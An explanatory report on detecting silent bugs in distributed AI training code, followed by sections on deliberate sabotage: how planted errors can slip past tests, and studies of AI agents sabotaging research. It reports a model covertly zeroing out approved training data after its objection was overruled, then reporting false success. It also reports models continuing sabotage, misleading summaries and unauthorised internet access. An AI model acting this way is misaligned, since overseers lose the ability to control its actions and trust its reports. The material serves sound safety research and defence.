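When several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, those copies must stay equal. Suppose two GPUs calculate gradients of 2 and 4 for the same weight. They should exchange these gradients and both use the average, 3. If the exchange never happens, one GPU uses 2 and the other uses 4, so their copies of the weight no longer match.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent error in the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. Weights on different GPUs diverged while the loss looked healthy. The developers took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

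The researchers' tool, TrainCheck, learns such rules by observing training programs that work correctly, including tutorials, and then checks whether new runs follow them. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) introduced an older tool, whose developers derived its checks from a catalogue of known mistakes. Learned rules could also catch mistakes that nobody had catalogued.

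Each learned rule has to specify when it applies. With tensor parallelism, for example, GPUs hold different parts of a matrix, and those parts should not be equal. A rule that required them to be equal would raise false alarms in correct programs. The examples the rules are learned from therefore need to vary enough to separate real requirements from coincidences.

To test TrainCheck, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors with different causes. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training iteration, and it also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. But people had already found all 20 errors by other means, so those errors may not be typical of the ones that remain hidden.

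Another weakness of learning from existing programs is that they may contain the bug themselves. The averaging bug was in popular libraries for years, so a run that contained it would have looked normal. TrainCheck could have learned the faulty behaviour as a rule, or at least failed to flag it.

### Comparing many GPUs with one

A small model that fits on one GPU can serve as a reference for the program that splits it across several. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, built a tool around this comparison. It works in five steps:

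1. Run the single-GPU program twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. The differences between the two runs give an error limit for each intermediate result.
2. Read the developer's notes on how the distributed program splits each matrix.
3. Run one training step in both programs, with the same starting weights and data.
4. Reassemble the pieces from the distributed run and compare them with the reference. For a reference result A and a reassembled result B, the error is ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖.
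5. If an error exceeds its limit, give each part of the model identical inputs in both programs. This stops errors from spreading, so only the faulty part still disagrees.

The researchers tested TTrace on Megatron-LM (NVIDIA's library for training language models across many GPUs) and the related TransformerEngine. It detected all 11 known bugs they reproduced, as well as three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. The 14 bugs included mistakes in loss scaling, gradient exchange and weight updates.

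| Kind of mistake | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 8 | The program scales the loss incorrectly when GPUs work on different data |
| Wrong communication | 4 | The optimiser fails to update some weights |
| Missing communication | 2 | GPUs don't combine their gradients for the normalisation weights |

One bug made the program select the wrong embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to differ from the reference by 3%. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds, about 440 times as fast. It runs for only one step before training, so it adds no overhead to the main run.

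The error limits depend on how much a model's layers amplify rounding errors. The researchers show that if each layer barely amplifies small changes, the forward error after L layers should be roughly L·ε, where ε is the format's relative rounding error. In the backward pass, gradient error grows roughly as Cᵏε after k layers, where C is the growth factor per layer. Over 100 layers, rounding errors grow by a factor of 2.7 if C is 1.01, but by nearly 14,000 if C is 1.1, which would force the test to accept almost any result.

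In Jiang, Fu and colleagues' experiments, rounding errors stayed close to ε even in models with 128 layers, while the two bugs they plotted caused errors of about 100ε. In bf16, that is about 40% of the correct result's size, so these bugs were easy to tell from rounding. A subtler mistake could stay within the limit. The researchers don't report how often their limits reject correct programs.

The theory also relies on the model being newly initialised. Rounding errors can grow much larger later in training, as they did with FlashAttention-3, so limits from the first step may not suit a saved checkpoint.

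TTrace would probably have missed the SmolLM3 bug, because it replaces the starting weights in both programs with matching ones. It could have caught the averaging bug if the reference had processed the whole batch at once and the sequences had different lengths. It can't detect a faulty kernel that both programs use in the same way.

### Proving the parallel plan

A comparison on a small model doesn't guarantee that the same program will work on thousands of GPUs. TrainVerify (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a plan for distributing the work across GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the original model.

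Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and the plan splits W into W₁ and W₂ and x into x₁ and x₂. One GPU computes W₁x₁, another computes W₂x₂, and they add their results. With symbols in place of numbers, a verifier can prove that

W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ = Wx

for every possible input. If the plan leaves out the exchange, the first GPU has only W₁x₁ and the proof fails.

Checking every number in a large model would take too long. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) explains that TrainVerify checks the plan in stages and replaces large matrices with smaller ones. Zulkifli reports in *TrainVerify* that the tool handled plans for up to 8,192 GPUs.

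TrainVerify rules out mistakes in communication, assigning work to devices, splitting matrices and scaling. It also catches mistakes in the order of work between pipeline stages by checking which calculations depend on which data. It found two new bugs. In one, a plan split a matrix along a dimension that can't be split, and in the other, a plan left results unconnected in the backward pass.

The proof needs a graph of the training program's operations, and engineers may have to add some information by hand. Using smaller matrices also assumes that the operations behave linearly, which limits what the proof covers. Jiang, Fu and colleagues point out that even a verified graph doesn't rule out bugs in the kernels or in the software that runs the plan. Their test can catch some of those bugs because it compares the numbers the program produces.

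*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* extends the idea to versions of the same model in different frameworks. These versions can differ in more ways than a model and its parallel plan, so the system discovers rules as it runs for rewriting one version into the other, instead of relying only on a fixed list.

### Comparing different programs bit by bit

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that compares a suspicious run with a second run that should produce bit-for-bit identical results. Unlike a replay, the second run can use an older version of the program, a different kernel or another framework.

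OpGuard records a short fingerprint at points that both programs should reach, such as each attention block. It then matches the two sequences and reports the first fingerprint that differs. As with ByteDance's replays, engineers don't have to choose a tolerance, but both programs must use the same random seeds and add numbers in the same order.

In one ByteDance run on about a thousand GPUs, the gradient norm triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause, which was a race condition in the backward kernel for embeddings. It corrupted a few rows when rare patterns of tokens appeared. Compared with a healthy run, the loss was identical at step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081. That difference would not show on a loss curve, but a bitwise comparison can detect it.

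In eight months of use, OpGuard helped engineers diagnose 20 production bugs, including 11 that earlier attempts had failed to diagnose, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. In one of the 20, two frameworks left different tokens out of the loss. On open-source training programs, OpGuard helped diagnose four new issues and six long-standing bugs.

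## What changes if the error is deliberate?

Every detection rate so far is an average over some set of errors, such as mutants, past bugs or faults on defective chips. For example, Du and colleagues' mutants passed KernelBench's official test 16.9% of the time. That figure is a reasonable forecast for new mistakes that resemble the mutants, because accidental mistakes don't depend on how the test works. But a person or model that inserts an error deliberately will look for one that the test misses. A defender then needs to know whether any harmful error can pass, which an average does little to show.

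An author who can run a test before submitting the code can keep trying errors until one passes. If the test catches 90% of a certain kind of error, a single error has a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 22 unrelated errors passes is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Automated searches for fast kernels exploit weak tests in much the same way, without any hostile intent. Developers can limit this by hiding the final test's inputs from the author and allowing only a few submissions.

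Some methods remain useful when the error is deliberate because they cover every error of a given kind. A machine-checked proof is one example, provided that someone other than the code's author writes the specification. However, a proof over the real numbers doesn't rule out rounding errors.

Random sampling also works if the training program chooses which calls to check only after the kernel has returned its outputs, because the kernel then can't behave differently on the checked calls. If the program checks 1% of calls, and m calls contain an error large enough for the comparison to detect, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99ᵐ. That is 99% for one wrong call, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300, wherever the author placed them. Checking mainly unusual categories of calls works well for accidental bugs but gives no such guarantee for deliberate ones, because engineers would have to guess which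 category the author chose.

### Errors that look like rounding

Shi's legal set is the range of outputs that correct kernels can return for a given input. A test that accepts every output in this set must also accept a faulty kernel's output that falls within it. Shi states this as a formal limit on what such a test can establish from a single run. The limit applies to both accidental and deliberate errors.

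An error can escape because the test accepts much more than the legal set, which a tighter limit would fix. It can also escape because the result for the tested input stays inside the set, in which case the tester needs different inputs or more detailed outputs. Two of Shi's mutants changed the losses of individual rows in a cross-entropy kernel, but the test missed both because it compared only the average over all rows. When the kernel returned each row's loss separately, the test caught them.

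Averaging over many runs doesn't easily solve the problem, because correct kernels can be biased too. In Shi's experiments, the gradient from one correct Unsloth kernel differed from the fp64 value in the same direction in every run. Correct normalisation kernels were biased in the same direction in 56% to 64% of runs, compared with the 50% expected from symmetric errors. A test that pools runs would need a limit on how biased a correct kernel can be, which Shi leaves to future work.

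Shi's tool, numoracle, is slightly stricter than assumed in the formal limit. In its normal mode, it leaves out combinations of rounding errors that are possible but extremely unlikely, so it can reject some legal outputs. It is also very good at detecting kernels that cut off extra digits instead of rounding. If the uncertainty before storage is at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring values, the tool rejects each affected output with a probability of about 1/4 or more. Over 100 outputs, the chance of missing the fault is about one in a million.

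That calculation assumes that the exact values fall at random between neighbouring representable numbers and that the fault affects all 100 outputs. Both assumptions are reasonable for many accidental faults, but a defender can't rely on them if someone chose the fault.

Developers can shrink the set of legal outputs by giving the kernel's author less freedom. If the specification fixes every rounding and the order of every addition, only one output is legal for each input. An independent program that follows the same specification can then expose a change in a single bit. Browne and colleagues' proofs of exact fp32 equality impose this kind of restriction. The restriction makes kernels slower, so developers might reserve it for calculations where sabotage would do the most harm.

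### A random check that the author can't prepare for

Matrix multiplication allows a stronger guarantee. Freivalds' algorithm, which engineers use to detect hardware faults, checks a computed product C of matrices A and B by testing whether Cw = A(Bw) for a random vector w. The test misses an error D = C − AB when Dw = 0.

A checksum with a fixed w, such as a column of ones, isn't guaranteed to detect a deliberate error. For any fixed w with more than one entry, some nonzero errors D satisfy Dw = 0, and repeating the test with the same w will never detect them. An author who knows w could in principle choose one of these errors.

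Now suppose the checking program draws each entry of w as +1 or −1 at random, after the kernel has returned C. The error D is then fixed, so the bound for Freivalds' algorithm applies. In exact arithmetic, the probability that k independent columns all miss a wrong product is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This holds for every error, even if the author knows how the check works, as long as the author can't predict w.

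Before drawing w, the program must copy C to memory that the kernel can't change. It must also use random numbers that the kernel can't read, and separate code must calculate A(Bw) from the correct inputs. These precautions matter because some KernelBench submissions passed by reading the reference's answer from memory.

Rounding weakens the guarantee. Let τ be the largest difference that the check ignores, and suppose that the check's own rounding error is never larger than τ. A wrong row can then pass only if its entry in Dw lies between −2τ and 2τ. If one output in the row is wrong by e, flipping its sign in w moves that entry by 2|e|. When |e| is more than 2τ, the two possible values are more than 4τ apart, so at most one can lie in the range. The exact-arithmetic bound therefore becomes

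chance of a miss ≤ 2⁻ᵏ, if at least one output is wrong by more than 2τ.

The check can still catch smaller errors if they affect many outputs. Let s be the square root of the sum of the squared errors in a row. If s is greater than 2τ, a standard result called the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives each random column a detection probability of at least

(1 − 4τ²/s²)² / 3.

For s = 4τ, this is about 19%, so 23 random columns would miss the error less than 1% of the time.

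The size of τ depends heavily on the number format. In a row of 4,096 bf16 outputs between 1 and 2, the storage rounding errors typically sum to about 0.14. If τ is five times that, the guarantee covers a single wrong output only when its error is at least about 1.4, which is as large as the outputs themselves. If the program checks fp32 outputs instead, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.00002, although rounding inside each sum makes the real threshold higher.

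The remaining errors are small but may still be harmful. GPT-2 training with FlashAttention collapsed even though every operation rounded correctly. The random check also covers only the multiplication, so it can't detect a wrong formula elsewhere in the kernel.

### How well do reviewers find planted flaws?

Reviewers can look for flaws by reading the code as well as testing it. ASMR-Bench, a benchmark published in April 2026, measures how well they find deliberate flaws in machine-learning research. For each of nine existing codebases, its designers prepared an honest version that reproduced a key finding and one or two sabotaged versions that led to a different conclusion. One sabotaged version cut the training data to a tenth and changed the cases under study, and the original effect disappeared.

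Each auditor received a paper and a codebase with a 50% chance of sabotage. The auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five fixes, in order of preference. The benchmark uses two main measures:

- **AUROC** is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1.
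- **Top-1 fix rate** is the share of sabotaged codebases for which the auditor's first fix corrects the sabotage. The top-5 rate counts a success if any of the five fixes does.

| Auditor | Who wrote the sabotage | AUROC | Top-1 fix rate | Top-5 fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | People | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People helped by language models | People | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |
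| Best result from any model | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 73% |

The human auditors had only two hours for each codebase and relied heavily on language models to understand it.

An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 would be of limited use if sabotage were rare. If its scores for honest and sabotaged code follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest code would catch about 27% of sabotaged code. Only about one alarm in 200 would be real if one codebase in 1,000 contained sabotage.

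Many false alarms came from ordinary bugs and odd design choices in the original research code. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors all overestimated the probability that unsabotaged code had been sabotaged. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 often gave sabotaged code too low a probability of sabotage, even when it proposed the correct fix.

The flaws were in experiments, so these rates don't apply directly to kernels. Reviewers might do better on kernels, which, unlike new experiments, usually have a trusted reference to check against. When the flaw was a formal error in code or mathematics, as most kernel errors are, Gemini's five suggested fixes nearly always included the right one. It failed mainly on questionable experimental choices, such as unsuitable data or settings. But optimised GPU code can be hard to read, and nobody has run a similar trial on it. The models in the trial are several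 generations old, so both auditors and saboteurs may now be more capable.

Sabotage was also difficult to carry out. Most of the designers' first attempts failed because small changes rarely altered an experiment's conclusion. The designers could rerun the experiment and try a different change, but a closely monitored model would have fewer chances to do that unnoticed.

### Do models sabotage research?

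The same wrong line of code could be a mistake, an attempt to score well on a test, or sabotage. To judge intent, investigators need evidence beyond the error itself, such as the model's written reasoning, the history of its edits, and whether it reported what it had done.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had that kind of evidence in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an Anthropic study. They gave twelve models the role of a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory that planned to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. In the scenario, the agent had already objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent, and the project lead had overruled the objection.

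In the run that the researchers describe most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly". It then replaced the data defining the planned change with zeros. Training ran for three hours and finished normally, but did not make the change. The agent reported success without mentioning the replacement. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary had left out any changes.

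A kernel test couldn't have caught this, because the arithmetic was correct. The laboratory could have compared a fingerprint of the data the job loaded with one of the approved data. It could also have checked whether training had the intended effect, since the diagnostic measurements barely changed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of its 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models never intervened covertly in their 200 runs, though each openly blocked or changed the job in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. Open interference is still a problem for a laboratory, but the team at least knows that something has changed.

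These figures don't estimate how often models sabotage real work, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would provoke bad behaviour and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so awareness of a possible test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage. Twenty runs without sabotage don't prove that a model is safe either, since they are compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 16% in the same scenario.

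*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found much lower rates. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. In many of these cases, the model was overeager and took its role or goal too far. Making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the sabotage rate close to zero.

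The UK's AI Security Institute tested four Claude models on safety research in 297 scenarios and found no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). In a second test, each model took over research that another model had already begun to sabotage.

| Model | Runs in which it continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
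| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier model had reasoned about, it presented its work misleadingly in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Real work may rarely begin with another model's sabotage, but the second test is relevant to laboratories where several models work on the same code.

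It is encouraging that no model sabotaged code unprompted in the 297 scenarios, but this doesn't rule out a low rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, zero cases would suggest a rate below about 1%. A large laboratory may give its agents many thousands of tasks, so even a much lower rate could matter. The scenarios also weren't a random sample, and all four models could reliably tell them from real use when asked, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

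### How developers assess the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage as a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. One of its examples is altering the results of safety research, "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". An accidental kernel bug that corrupted a safety experiment could therefore count as sabotage.

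Anthropic listed eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Those closest to research code are doing deliberately poor work on safety research, undermining particular safety projects, adding backdoors to code and poisoning the training data of future models. For Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It argued that:

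1. its training methods were unlikely to give a model coherent, dangerous goals;
2. its tests had found no evidence of such goals;
3. Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests;
4. limits on the model's ability to reason secretly and carry out complex plans would make it hard to get past monitoring.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed a companion report in which Anthropic made the same argument. METR agreed with the overall rating but found parts of the reasoning weak. It was uncertain about the third claim because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved differently in them.

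METR also wanted better evidence of what the model couldn't do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five originally said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

Some of METR's recommendations apply directly to numerical code. METR recommended testing code review by trying to get bad changes through it. It also recommended using several different language models for important reviews, since a single model might miss a problem or collude with the model it was checking, and raising the share of Claude Code use that Anthropic monitored from 10% to nearly 100%.

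By August, Anthropic had changed both the definition and the rating of the threat. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that this definition excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. A kernel bug that corrupts a safety experiment now counts only if it comes from misaligned behaviour, although the damage is the same either way.

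Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part,

risk = probability × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

A model that sabotages only research it objects to would be a case of context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considers the expected harm from this kind of misalignment low, but is less confident about it than about misalignment that would appear in most situations.

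The case for low overall risk depends heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were wrong. It also expects monitoring to catch a model attempting sabotage, because the model would probably have to reason about it many times before succeeding. Mowshowitz doubts that monitors would recognise this reasoning among the milder misbehaviour that developers already tolerate.

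Anthropic's calculations indicated a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the added uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and reports three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, which weakens its argument that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour.

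METR also reviewed the August assessment of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. This makes it a weaker independent check than the February review, for which Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

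The risk also depends on how much work people hand over. Anthropic wrote in February that serious sabotage would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood would depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
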